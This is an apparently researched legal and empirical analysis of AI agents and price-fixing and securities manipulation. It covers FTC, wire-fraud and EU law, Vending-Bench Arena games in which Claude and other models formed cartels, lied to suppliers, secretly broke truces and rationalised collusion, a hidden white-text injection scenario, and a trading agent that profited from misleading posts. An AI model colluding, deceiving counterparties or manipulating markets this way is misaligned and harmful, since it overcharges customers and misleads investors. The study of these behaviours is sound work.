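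### Invitations to collude under the FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a broader law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. The Commission applies it to invitations to collude even when the rival does not accept.

In 2004, Valassis and News America were the only US publishers of the coupon booklets found in Sunday newspapers. A price war had driven the price of a full page from about $6 per thousand booklets to below $5. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) alleges that Valassis executives knew News America would be monitoring their quarterly call with securities analysts, so the chief executive opened the call with an offer. Valassis would bid no lower than $6 for News America's customers, but would defend its own customers at whatever price was necessary. It would honour its four outstanding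 bids to News America's customers only until 1 August. If it did not soon see "concrete evidence" that News America was reciprocating, it would resume the price war.

Making the offer in public was no defence. The Commission argued that News America might have found a public offer more credible than a private one, because securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts. The evidence did not support a charge that News America had accepted. But the Commission pointed out that acceptance can be hard to detect and that even an offer nobody accepts shows a rival what the sender wants. It also saw no legitimate business purpose that banning such offers would obstruct.

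The settlement barred Valassis for twenty years from inviting a competitor to fix prices or divide up customers, and from agreeing with one to do so. Valassis admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

Most earlier cases concerned private conversations, which are closer to an agent's email. The FTC lists six consent orders from the 1990s, beginning with one against Quality Trailer Products in 1992. In the 1998 case against Stone Container, the alleged invitation was partly public. Because the companies settled, these orders show how the FTC reads Section 5, not how a court would.

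Section 5 is still the US law that best fits a price-fixing email that an AI agent sends and a rival rejects. The Commission doesn't have to show that the two firms could have monopolised a market, although it stressed that Valassis had only one rival. It considers intent alongside the likely effect and any business justification. In Valassis it alleged a deliberate strategy, so it is unclear how far the Commission could act against a firm where nobody chose to send the email.

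### Wire fraud

A rejected proposal has also led to criminal convictions. In June 1988, General Motors asked its two previous suppliers of a power-steering part, Ames Sintering and Deco-Grand, to bid for the next contract. Ames had been supplying 40% of the parts and Deco-Grand 60%. Jose Cornudella, a manager at Ames, called Keith Hale at Deco-Grand and proposed rigging the bids so that each company kept its share. Hale said he would consider it, then contacted the government. Hale declined the proposal after further calls across state lines and a meeting.

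The Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. Ames Sintering Co* (1990) upheld convictions for wire fraud, which requires a scheme to defraud someone of money or property and the use of wire communications to further it. The scheme does not have to succeed, so the convictions stood even though Hale was cooperating with the government and never meant to take part. Ames, Cornudella and a sales representative had pleaded guilty while reserving the right to appeal. Each felony count carried up to five years in prison.

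This comes close to creating the crime of attempted price-fixing that Congress left out of Section 1. The theory may also work better for bids than for ordinary prices. General Motors had asked for competing bids and would have received two that the bidders had arranged between themselves. But a customer who pays a list price of $60 may not have been told anything false about how the seller set it.

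The Sixth Circuit also upheld the charge that Ames had conspired with its own employees, a charge that the *Copperweld* rule would have barred under the Sherman Act. This ruling helps prosecutors only if the company has human conspirators. If an AI agent wrote the proposal alone, prosecutors would also struggle to find anyone who intended to defraud a customer.

### Silence in EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms can engage in a concerted practice by coordinating their conduct even without an explicit deal, so a firm that receives a proposal and says nothing faces more legal risk than it would in the United States.

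The leading case on messages began in Lithuania, where travel agencies shared an online booking system called E-TURAS. At 12:20 on 27 August 2009, its administrator sent a notice through the system's internal mail that the system would cap online discounts at 3% from 14:00 that day. Agencies could offer larger discounts only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority later fined agencies that had not objected, including some that said they had never read the notice.

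The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2016, in a judgment reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*. It held that, because of the presumption of innocence, a court can't infer from the sending of a notice alone that the recipients ought to have known its contents. But if an agency did know, a court could presume that it had taken part. The agency could rebut that presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the notice to the authorities or presenting other evidence, such as a record of systematically giving discounts above 3%. Since the agencies couldn't tell who else had received the notice, a clear objection to the administrator could count as distancing.

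A concerted practice also requires conduct on the market that results from the coordination. EU law presumes this link when a firm learns of its competitors' plans and remains in the market, so a firm can become liable by reading a message, saying nothing and continuing to trade.

An email from one rival is weaker evidence than the E-TURAS notice because it changes nothing automatically. The cap in the notice took effect the same afternoon, and an agency that did nothing would apply it by default. A firm that ignores an email and keeps its old price behaves as it would have if the email had never arrived.

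EU law may be more lenient towards the sender than Section 5 of the FTC Act. A concerted practice needs at least two participants, so if B clearly refuses, A seems to have nobody to coordinate with. A is in a worse position if B stays silent. Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) points out that a platform operator cannot claim ignorance of anticompetitive terms that it introduced. A firm that uses an AI agent, however, may not know what was in the message the agent sent.

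### When B's own agent files the email

Suppose an AI agent manages B's inbox. It opens A's proposal, labels it "competitor pricing" and files it, and no employee sees it. Under *Eturas*, a travel agency could defend itself by proving that it had not looked at the notice. B can truthfully say that no person looked at the proposal, but a regulator might reply that B's agent did.

The European Commission's guidelines give the regulator some support. *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage from them that compares an algorithm to an employee under the firm's direction and makes the firm liable even if algorithms informed its actions. If an employee had opened the email, B would have struggled to deny knowing about it. But the passage is about the prices a firm charges, not about what the firm knows. A spam filter also processes every message, and it would be strange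 to say that a company knows everything in its spam folder.

The agent's next action probably matters more. If it also sets B's prices and moves them to the level A proposed, B will have to explain why. The agent's log may record that it opened the email minutes before the change.

Some messages may be invisible to B's staff. Prompers and colleagues describe text in a tiny white font on a white background, which a person will miss but an AI agent can read and may follow. Competitors could put such text in material they publish regularly, telling each other's agents to raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. B's employees wouldn't see the proposal, so B would have to rely on its agent to flag it before anyone could object. A firm that lets an agent read its mail should therefore have the agent pass any message from a competitor about prices to a lawyer, who can send a clear refusal.

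### What competition agencies have published

No competition agency appears to have issued a statement in 2025 or 2026 about a lone proposal sent by an AI agent. The closest is probably *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) summarises four risks the post identifies: rivals using software to carry out an agreement, rivals using software to exchange information, algorithms that respond predictably to each other, and advanced systems that learn to coordinate without any human intending it. An offer that a rival rejects fits none of these, because no coordination follows.

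A few days later, the CMA (2026) told businesses that if an AI agent they use does something illegal, "you are responsible", but that guidance concerns consumer law. An OECD note on competition says the lack of direct human control makes attribution harder under laws that depend on intent.

In a speech for the US Justice Department, Glad discussed agents sent by people who were already conspiring. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in 2026, but it concerns dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

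### One email under each law

Suppose firms A and B account for 90% of a product's sales, new firms can't easily enter the market, and both charge $50 a unit. A has told its AI agent to improve profits and given it control of prices and an email account. On Thursday, the agent writes to B's sales manager: "We are going to $60 a unit on Monday. Will you do the same?" Nobody at A knows about the email. The table compares three responses, and the last row assumes that the firms sell in the EU.

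| Law | B refuses | B ignores the email and stays at $50 | B says nothing and charges $60 on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | No agreement | No agreement | A jury could infer an agreement from the offer and the matching price |
| Sherman Act, Section 2 | The market share is high enough for an attempt, but nobody at A had the intent | Same result | Joint monopoly power is likely, but intent at A is still missing |
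| FTC Act, Section 5 | Probably an invitation to collude, leading to an order | Same result | An invitation, and possibly collusion as well |
| Wire fraud | Unlikely, since nobody at A planned to defraud buyers | Unlikely | Unlikely for A |
| EU Article 101 | Probably no concerted practice | B is at risk if it knew of the email, but its unchanged price is a good defence | A court could presume a concerted practice |

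Silently accepting the offer is the most dangerous response for B. B's manager knew of the offer and set the proposed price, to the dollar, on the proposed day, which is difficult to explain as an independent decision. The case against A still depends on whether a machine can make an agreement on A's behalf.

If A's manager had told the agent to ask whether B would fix prices, the intent missing under Section 2 would be easy to establish, and A could be charged with attempted monopolisation even if B refused. If the $60 were a bid to a hospital that had asked both firms to compete, prosecutors could also consider wire fraud.

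### Withdrawing a proposal the firm never authorised

A's manager finds the email on Friday and wants to retract it. A sender with the necessary intent has already committed the offence, on the reasoning in American Airlines and Ames Sintering, and a retraction would not undo it. But the manager had no such intent, and a prompt retraction is good evidence of that. Waiting until Monday to see what B does would suggest that the manager did intend to fix prices. The law firm Bristows advises businesses to monitor their agents' output and intervene quickly if there is a risk of price coordination.

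A retraction doesn't remove the problem under Section 5, because B still knows that A was planning to charge $60. If A raises its price to $60 on Monday despite the retraction, B will learn that the agent's message was accurate. A would be safer postponing the increase and deciding on its price afresh, unless its records from before the email show an independent reason for the increase, such as higher costs.

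The retraction is also a message to a competitor about prices. "Please ignore that, we will be at $55" would disclose a second price. A person, preferably a lawyer, should write that the email was unauthorised, that A sets its prices independently and that it does not want a reply.

The EU rule on distancing was made for recipients, and it is less clear how far it helps a sender. A could also report the email to the competition authority, since the travel agency that reported the E-TURAS arrangement received immunity from fines. If B's manager has replied "yes", any agreement already exists, and withdrawing can only shorten it.

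## What AI agents do when they can email their competitors

Asil and Wollmann's Machine was hypothetical, and ChatGPT had no email account in 2023. Since then, Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has put AI agents in charge of competing vending machines, given them email and read their messages to each other. Some agents fixed prices in game after game, while others refused every time.

### How Vending-Bench Arena works

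The Arena is the competitive version of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single-player game in which an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email and moves the deliveries from a storeroom to the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or swap the goods, and customers write in to demand refunds. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes out of business. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

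The instructions give the agent a human name, Charles Paxton, and an employer, Vendings and Stuff. They tell it to maximise profits and that it will be judged solely on its "bank account balance" at the end of the year.

In the Arena, several agents run their own vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they write under pseudonyms, so an email's signature doesn't show which model sent it. The agents know that their rivals are also AI agents. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's work for the AI developer Anthropic, quotes a prompt that told each agent it was "competing against other agents" and threatened the weaker performers with shutdown. Every proposal in the Arena therefore goes from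 one AI agent to another, which is the hardest case for the law on agreements.

An agent that objects to a rival's conduct can email management. In the summer 2026 games, management never intervened. Every complaint got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

Customers in the Arena almost always buy from the cheapest machine, so an agent that charges a few cents more than its neighbours can lose nearly all its sales. This leads to price wars, and the agents can earn much more by agreeing to end them, at the customers' expense.

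In the solo game, the agent works for Vendings and Stuff. If all the agents in an Arena game work for it too, they resemble three employees of one company, and under the *Copperweld* rule their deals would not count as a conspiracy. A lawyer would therefore want to know who owned the machines before calling any of these deals a crime. The emails are still good evidence of how agents treat a competitor, because the agents compete for separate scores and often describe their deals as collusion.

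### Which models colluded in 2026

The first widely reported cartel came in February, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Futurism reported that the model fixed prices with its rivals and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.6, its successor Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

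Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, did nothing on that list except price-fixing, which it did less often. In one game it agreed to a deal by email and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games that Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It started every cartel in those games. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations but issued none, and GPT-5.5, which had joined cartels in earlier games, turned them all down.

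Because five games are very few, Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, but Andon Labs found that this only partly explained the result. After allowing for the number of emails, Fable 5 still wrote about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

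In July, Opus 5 played six games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It proposed or joined a cartel in all six. Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, reports that Opus 5 refused on ethical grounds in the early rounds and later gave in.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026) covers four Arena games in which, unlike in the earlier pattern, no agent colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times across the four games and rejected it every time.

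| Model | Month of report | Rivals in the Arena | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, less often than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Started every cartel in five games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Proposed or joined cartels in six games out of six |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

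Opus 5 colluded six times out of six and Opus 5.5 none out of four, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But the two models had different opponents. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which at one point suggested a minimum price itself, while neither of Opus 5.5's rivals took part in any collusion. A model that rejects its own idea of colluding might still agree when a competitor keeps proposing it, as Opus 4.8 did with Fable 5. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are better evidence than its lack of collusion, because they show that it saw the opportunity.

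Opus 5.5 refused to collude with competitors, but it still lied to a supplier. To get a low price from a new supplier, it multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had in front of it, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the model's treatment of competitors changed much more than its treatment of suppliers.

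Collusion didn't win games either. Fable 5 finished last of three, and Opus 5 lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some press reports suggest otherwise because they present Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as an Arena score, but it is the model's average from playing alone. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without a cartel. These results don't show that cartels are unprofitable. A cartel raises the profits of all its members, but the Arena's winner is whoever gains most, so an agent can profit from overcharging its customers and still lose.

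### A floor of $2.15 and a price of $2.14

According to Vending Times, the agents began coordinating once they learned that their machines would compete on the same busy street. But their deals were fragile. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechCrunch reported that the minimum was $2.15 and that GPT-5.6 Sol charged $2.14.

If customers buy from the cheapest machine, an agent can win all of them by undercutting the others by one cent. Suppose the drink costs each agent $1 and 90 customers a day want one. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 and earns $34.50. If one cheats and charges $2.14, it could sell all 90 and earn $102.60, nearly three times as much, while the other two earn nothing.

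It keeps that income only until the others notice. Suppose they then start a price war that cuts the price to $1.10, at which each agent earns $3 a day. If they respond the next morning, the cheat is worse off by the fourth day than if it had kept its word. If they take a week to notice, it stays ahead for about three weeks. A vending machine cartel therefore depends on agents checking each other's prices often.

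Agents also have a reason to break agreements because they know that the game ends after a year and that only the final balance counts. On the last day nobody can retaliate, so every agent does better by cheating. Knowing this, an agent has less reason to keep its word the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. Real firms rarely know when they will stop competing, so their agreements may last longer than those in the Arena.

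The agents broke many promises in the July games. TechRepublic reports that, across all runs, Opus 5 broke eleven truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Without the number of truces each model made, these totals can't show which was the least reliable partner. Some of Opus 5's breaches were plainly deliberate, though. Miranda describes a pact with Kimi K3 that Opus 5 promised to keep all year. Opus 5 broke the pact twelve days later without telling Kimi K3, and admitted it only after another week. In a different game, Opus 5 sent an email with a subject line calling for an end to the price war, while its own records showed that it planned to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products.

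A human executive who did this would have a poor defence, since a secret plan to cheat doesn't prevent an agreement under Section 1.

### Dividing the products and controlling the supplies

Some agents tried to find a deal that didn't look like price-fixing. At one point Opus 5 suggested that the agents divide the product lines among themselves instead of agreeing on prices, and reasoned that this would involve no anticompetitive agreement. That was wrong, because US courts treat an agreement between competitors to divide a market as illegal *per se*, just as they treat price-fixing. If one machine sells all the cola and another all the crisps, neither has a competitor for its product and each can charge what it likes. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 had already recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, so its suggestion looks like an attempt to get the same benefit without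 agreeing on prices.

Other deals involved supplies. An agent that finds a cheap wholesaler can resell to its rivals. Opus 5 offered its rivals discounts on bulk orders if they kept to agreed retail prices, so a rival that broke the agreement would lose its discount. Fable 5 had planned something similar, reasoning that a competitor who bought from it would be in "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Controlling supplies solves part of the problem with the $2.15 floor, because a supplier can punish a rival that cheats without cutting its own prices.

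GPT-5.6 Sol refused Opus 5's terms and reported them to management several times. It got only the automatic reply, whereas Howard Putnam's tape of the American Airlines call led to a lawsuit. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself proposed a price floor, so its record is mixed, but its reports show that an agent can recognise a rival's offer as improper and try to tell someone. A company that uses such agents would benefit from having a person read those reports.

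### What the agents wrote before they colluded

Andon Labs can read a model's reasoning as well as the emails it sends. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor called Owen, because cutting prices a penny at a time was hurting them both. By then it was "uncertain" whether explicit coordination would break competition rules. It thought the deal could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", and that at worst Owen would ignore the proposal.

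Andon Labs reads this as rationalisation. In its view, models want to do what their training rewarded but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they describe what they are about to do in respectable terms. The change of wording fits that account, and so does the phrase "plausible deniability", since someone who believes a plan is lawful has no need to deny it.

Lost context may account for part of the change. A year in the game produces far more text than a model can hold at once, so the software periodically replaces older text with a summary. Fable 5 may have lost its earlier verdict this way before it thought of writing to Owen. That could explain why the model raised the legal question again, but not why its new answer suited its plan. In other cases, Fable 5 acted much sooner after its verdict. It twice described a plan as "technically collusion" and went ahead with it.

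Fable 5 also underestimated the risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation that the recipient ignores.

Opus 4.8's reasoning was instead about whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for". It noted that the game let competitors exchange messages and had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It then concluded that "tacit price coordination" wasn't against the rules, and sent the email that led to the 34% increase. A few steps later it wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". Coordination by email isn't tacit, so calling it that mistakenly put unlawful conduct in the lawful category.

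When Opus 4.8 did refuse to collude, it tended to cite the risk. It once skipped a deal with an agent called George because the deal was risky and "probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. This difference matters for predicting what the models would do elsewhere, because an agent that refuses to avoid getting caught should collude more readily where nobody is watching, and nobody in the Arena ever punished a cartel.

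Fable 5 wouldn't commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, not how much harm it does. An invented insurance claim is easier to recognise as wrong than a friendly email about stabilising the market. If Andon Labs is right, training that penalises visible misconduct could leave price-fixing largely untouched. Opus 5.5's refusals suggest that developers can change this behaviour, although it's unclear whether its makers targeted collusion or the refusals were a by-product of something else.

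### Markets with and without messages

Andon Labs' reports compare one model with another, but they don't compare games with and without email. Researchers have to run the same market both ways to measure the effect of the messages.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models acting as sellers collude more when they can message each other. In a double auction, buyers post the prices they will pay and sellers the prices they will accept, and a trade takes place when two offers meet. Stock exchanges work roughly this way. Sellers that could message each other showed stronger signs of collusion. The tendency to collude varied by model and changed when the researchers added oversight or had an authority figure press the sellers for results.

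Lech Mazur's *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* (2025) gave agents in a similar market an optional chat channel without telling them what to use it for. Models from several developers used it to coordinate prices. The channel is reasonably similar to an ordinary email account, which a firm also gives an agent for other purposes.

Agents can keep prices high without email, so taking away their accounts may not prevent it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms over hundreds of periods. Each model had access to past prices and its own results and could leave notes for itself, but it couldn't write to its rival. Prices still settled above the competitive level. The models' notes and further tests suggested that they kept prices high to avoid starting a price war, which is also why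 Fable 5 considered writing to Owen.

Small changes in the instructions made a large difference to prices. None of the prompts mentioned collusion, but the model set lower prices when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units. A manager could choose between two such prompts without realising that the choice would affect what customers pay.

The lack of a message therefore gives customers limited protection, but it matters a great deal to the firm. Tacit collusion is lawful, and an agent with an email account can create evidence of a felony by writing to a competitor to arrange what it might have achieved without communicating.

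Knudsen (2026) reports in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic on how well AI agents work together led to cooperation on prices and to sabotage.

### Instructions, penalties and simulated customers

The Arena's agents work under instructions that a careful company wouldn't write. They are told to pursue profit and are scored on their bank balance. TechRepublic recommends that firms add explicit limits, including a ban on coordinating prices with competitors. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. A similar instruction about competitors might have prevented many of the Arena's cartels. The games are therefore better evidence of how agents behave when a firm sets a target without considering antitrust law than of how they behave when lawyers have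 reviewed the prompt. Many small firms are likely to set targets without considering antitrust law.

The games also lacked penalties, and in one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because it saw no clear penalty. Over six games it paid customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. A real cartel faces fines, private lawsuits and the chance that a partner will report it first. The games can't show whether an agent that weighs consequences would behave better under those conditions or put more effort into hiding the agreement.

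The hardest problem in interpreting these results is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not making a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". On that view, nobody is overcharged for water at $3, and fixing prices in the Arena is only a move in a game. The same model might refuse to write to a real competitor about real prices.

But awareness of a test can also make a model look better than it is. Opus 5.5 might have rejected collusion thirty times because it recognised the sort of situation in which evaluators look for misconduct. Test awareness is therefore as much a reason to doubt Opus 5.5's good record as Opus 5's bad one.

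When a model does excuse its collusion by saying it was in a simulation, that is little comfort either, because an agent that colludes only in simulations is safe only if it can tell when it is in one. A real pricing agent receives text about prices, stock and emails, much as an agent in the Arena does, and never sees a customer. If it mistook its employer's business for another test, it would have the same reasons to write to a competitor, and real people would pay the higher price. Fable 5 had said that price-fixing was wrong "even in a simulation", so in at least one run it had considered the excuse and rejected it before it thought of writing to Owen.

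A test with real money would remove much of this doubt. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. One business, Santa Picked Up, has made four sales and lost $177. Another, which prints funeral programmes at short notice, has made two sales and lost $503. The businesses sell such different things that their agents have no obvious reason to fix prices with each other. A direct test would need two agents selling the same product to real customers, and whoever ran it would risk committing price-fixing.

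## A trading agent that posts about the shares it holds

Testing securities fraud on real investors could itself be securities fraud, and experiments on price-fixing have the same difficulty. Byrd therefore ran the experiment in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) offline. He built a simulated stock market with its own social media feed and let a program that traded shares post to the feed. King and colleagues had reported a forecast that trading agents might learn to talk up a share and then sell it. Byrd believed he was the first to test that forecast.

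The program's only instruction was to "maximize rewards". Nobody told it to mislead anyone, and it had no information about what its actions meant. On average, it still made about 50% more money when it could post than when it couldn't.

### How Byrd's trader worked

The trader learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. About every 30 seconds, it received data on its holdings and recent snapshots of the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. It then chose how many shares to buy or sell, within a limit of 1,000 shares owned or sold short. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.) It also chose a number between −1 and 1 that set the mood of its next post.

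Software turned the mood into words such as "neutral" or "extremely negative" and put them into a prompt for Meta's small language model Llama 3.2, which wrote the post. Unlike in the AI agents described so far, the trading program controlled the language model. The program's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action, so it was not rewarded for accuracy.

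A second program, the follower, read a sample of posts about once a minute, labelled each one positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Byrd notes that many small investors on forums like Reddit's r/wallstreetbets also assume that mood predicts short-term prices. Unlike those investors, the follower could not learn to give less weight to an unreliable source.

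Byrd simulated the rest of the market by replaying real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one index fund on five days. The two programs traded against these recorded orders and could move the price, but the recorded orders couldn't react to a post. Llama had also written more than 500,000 other posts for the feed, commenting on the recorded orders.

### What the posts earned

Byrd first ran each program alone, then both together without the trader's posts, and finally both together with them. Each session lasted one hour. The averages below come from the paper's results for the nine securities.

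| Programs in the market | Trader's average profit | Follower's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Trader alone | $518 | – |
| Follower alone | – | $11 |
| Both, trader cannot post | $533 | −$17 |
| Both, trader can post | $803 | −$20 |

Posting added $270 a session to the trader's profit, which rose for seven of the nine securities and fell for Google and Palantir. The follower's losses grew by only about $2. One side's gain from a trade is the other side's loss, so almost all of the extra profit must have come from the recorded orders. The trader apparently gained more from the follower's effect on the price than from the follower's losses. Real manipulation also hurts people who never see the post but buy at the price it produced. But real traders might have cancelled their orders when the price jumped, whereas the recorded orders stayed in place.

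The size of the gain is uncertain. Profits varied widely, and a gap of at least $270 would arise by chance about one time in six, on a rough calculation that treats all 180 runs in each condition as independent. Byrd tested the posting trader only on the hour of trading it had practised on. When he ran the trader alone on a later half-hour that it hadn't seen, its average profit fell from $518 to $20.

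Byrd infers from the profits that the trader learned to steer the follower. He doesn't report how often the trader's posts were upbeat or gloomy, or whether upbeat posts tended to come before sales, so the experiment doesn't establish that the trader was running a classic pump-and-dump.

The posts he reprints do contain falsehoods. In one, Llama accused other traders of trying to "pump and dump" Apple and described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not taken place. In another, which the trading program ordered with a very high mood setting, Llama predicted a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" for Apple. The trading program controlled only the mood of the posts. It stood to gain from them but had no access to their meaning, while Llama wrote them and had nothing to gain. A prosecutor who wanted to combine the two would face the same objections that Asil and Wollmann faced with collective knowledge.

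### Pump-and-dump and scalping in numbers

Suppose a trading firm's AI agent runs a pump-and-dump on Halden Pharma. It holds 100,000 shares, which trade at $4, and falsely posts that Halden's heart drug has just won approval. The price climbs to $5.50, and the agent sells everything at an average of $5.20, receiving $520,000 for shares that were worth $400,000 that morning. An hour later Halden denies the story and the price drops back to $4. The people who bought the agent's shares have lost $120,000 between them, the same amount the agent gained. Anyone who bought from other sellers during that hour has lost money too.

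Scalping means recommending a share while secretly planning to sell it when the recommendation raises the price. Suppose the agent instead places an order to sell all its shares at $4.50 and then posts, "We own Halden and see $8 before we see $3." The price reaches $4.60, the agent's order goes through, and it makes $50,000. The agent has said nothing false about Halden's drug or finances, but readers might not have bought the shares if they had known that it planned to sell all of its own at $4.50.

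Both schemes also work in reverse, with a short sale followed by a gloomy post.

### Falsity, materiality, connection and scienter

The main US law is Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, together with Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under it. The rule prohibits schemes to defraud, untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths, in connection with buying or selling a security. A criminal conviction also requires a wilful violation. Section 9(a) of the same Act specifically covers manipulation, including false statements that a buyer or seller makes to induce others to trade, and trading that moves the price for that purpose. Prosecutors can also use 18 U.S.C. § 1348, a securities fraud statute modelled on the mail, wire and bank fraud laws.

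The post about the drug's approval is plainly false, but it is harder to judge whether an opinion is false. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that an opinion can be untrue if the speaker doesn't hold it, and misleading if it leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. An honest opinion is not fraud just because it turns out to be wrong.

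It's unclear whether an AI agent holds opinions, but a court may not have to decide. Someone who reads "we see $8" will assume that the author considered what Halden is worth. If the software chose an upbeat post because upbeat posts had been profitable, the reader doesn't know the most important fact about the recommendation. A court could establish that fact by comparing the post with how the system produced it.

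US law doesn't generally require people to announce their trades. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, but that a half-truth does. If the agent says it owns Halden and expects the price to reach $8 but doesn't mention that it plans to sell, the post may be a half-truth, because readers may infer that the agent intends to keep the shares.

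A false or misleading statement also has to be material. In ordinary securities cases, this means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the information important. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026) explains that courts haven't settled whether Section 1348 uses that test or a looser one from *Neder v. United States*, under which a statement need only be capable of influencing the people it targets. A false claim that a drug has been approved meets both tests. Calling a stock a "moonshot" might meet only the looser one, since it could sway followers who trade on enthusiasm even if a reasonable investor would ignore it.

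The connection to trading is the easiest element to prove, because the agent sells the shares it has just praised. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, unlike the SEC and prosecutors, must also prove that they relied on the deception and that it caused their loss.

Scienter, the mental state required for securities fraud, is the main obstacle. *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) defined it as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and held that negligence is not enough. Most appeals courts also accept severe recklessness, which means that the defendant knew of a danger of misleading investors or that the danger was too obvious to miss. If nobody at the trading firm read the Halden post, nobody intended to deceive. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes scienter as harder to analyse "where no individual formed the relevant intent".

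As worded, Section 9(a)'s rule on false statements is slightly wider, since it covers a seller who had reasonable grounds to believe that a statement was false. But the seller must have made the statement to induce a trade. The Securities Act of 1933 gives the SEC a better option. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of that Act, which cover fraud by sellers, require no scienter. A firm that carelessly let its agent post false news of an approval and sell shares as the price rose could face an SEC case even if it meant no harm.

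### Andrew Left and the opinion defence

Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, spent years publishing attacks on companies whose shares he had sold short, along with some recommendations to buy. On 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 of 17 counts. The Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) had charged him under Section 1348 and Rule 10b-5.

Left's trade in Nvidia closely resembles the scalping example. According to the Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, Left wrote to a portfolio manager in November 2018, "Do you want to make some fast money", and asked for a thesis on why Nvidia was oversold. Later that morning he took positions that would gain if the share price rose, including options that expired three days later. He then tweeted "Citron buys $NVDA" and "We see $165 before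 we see $120", when the share price was about $143.64.

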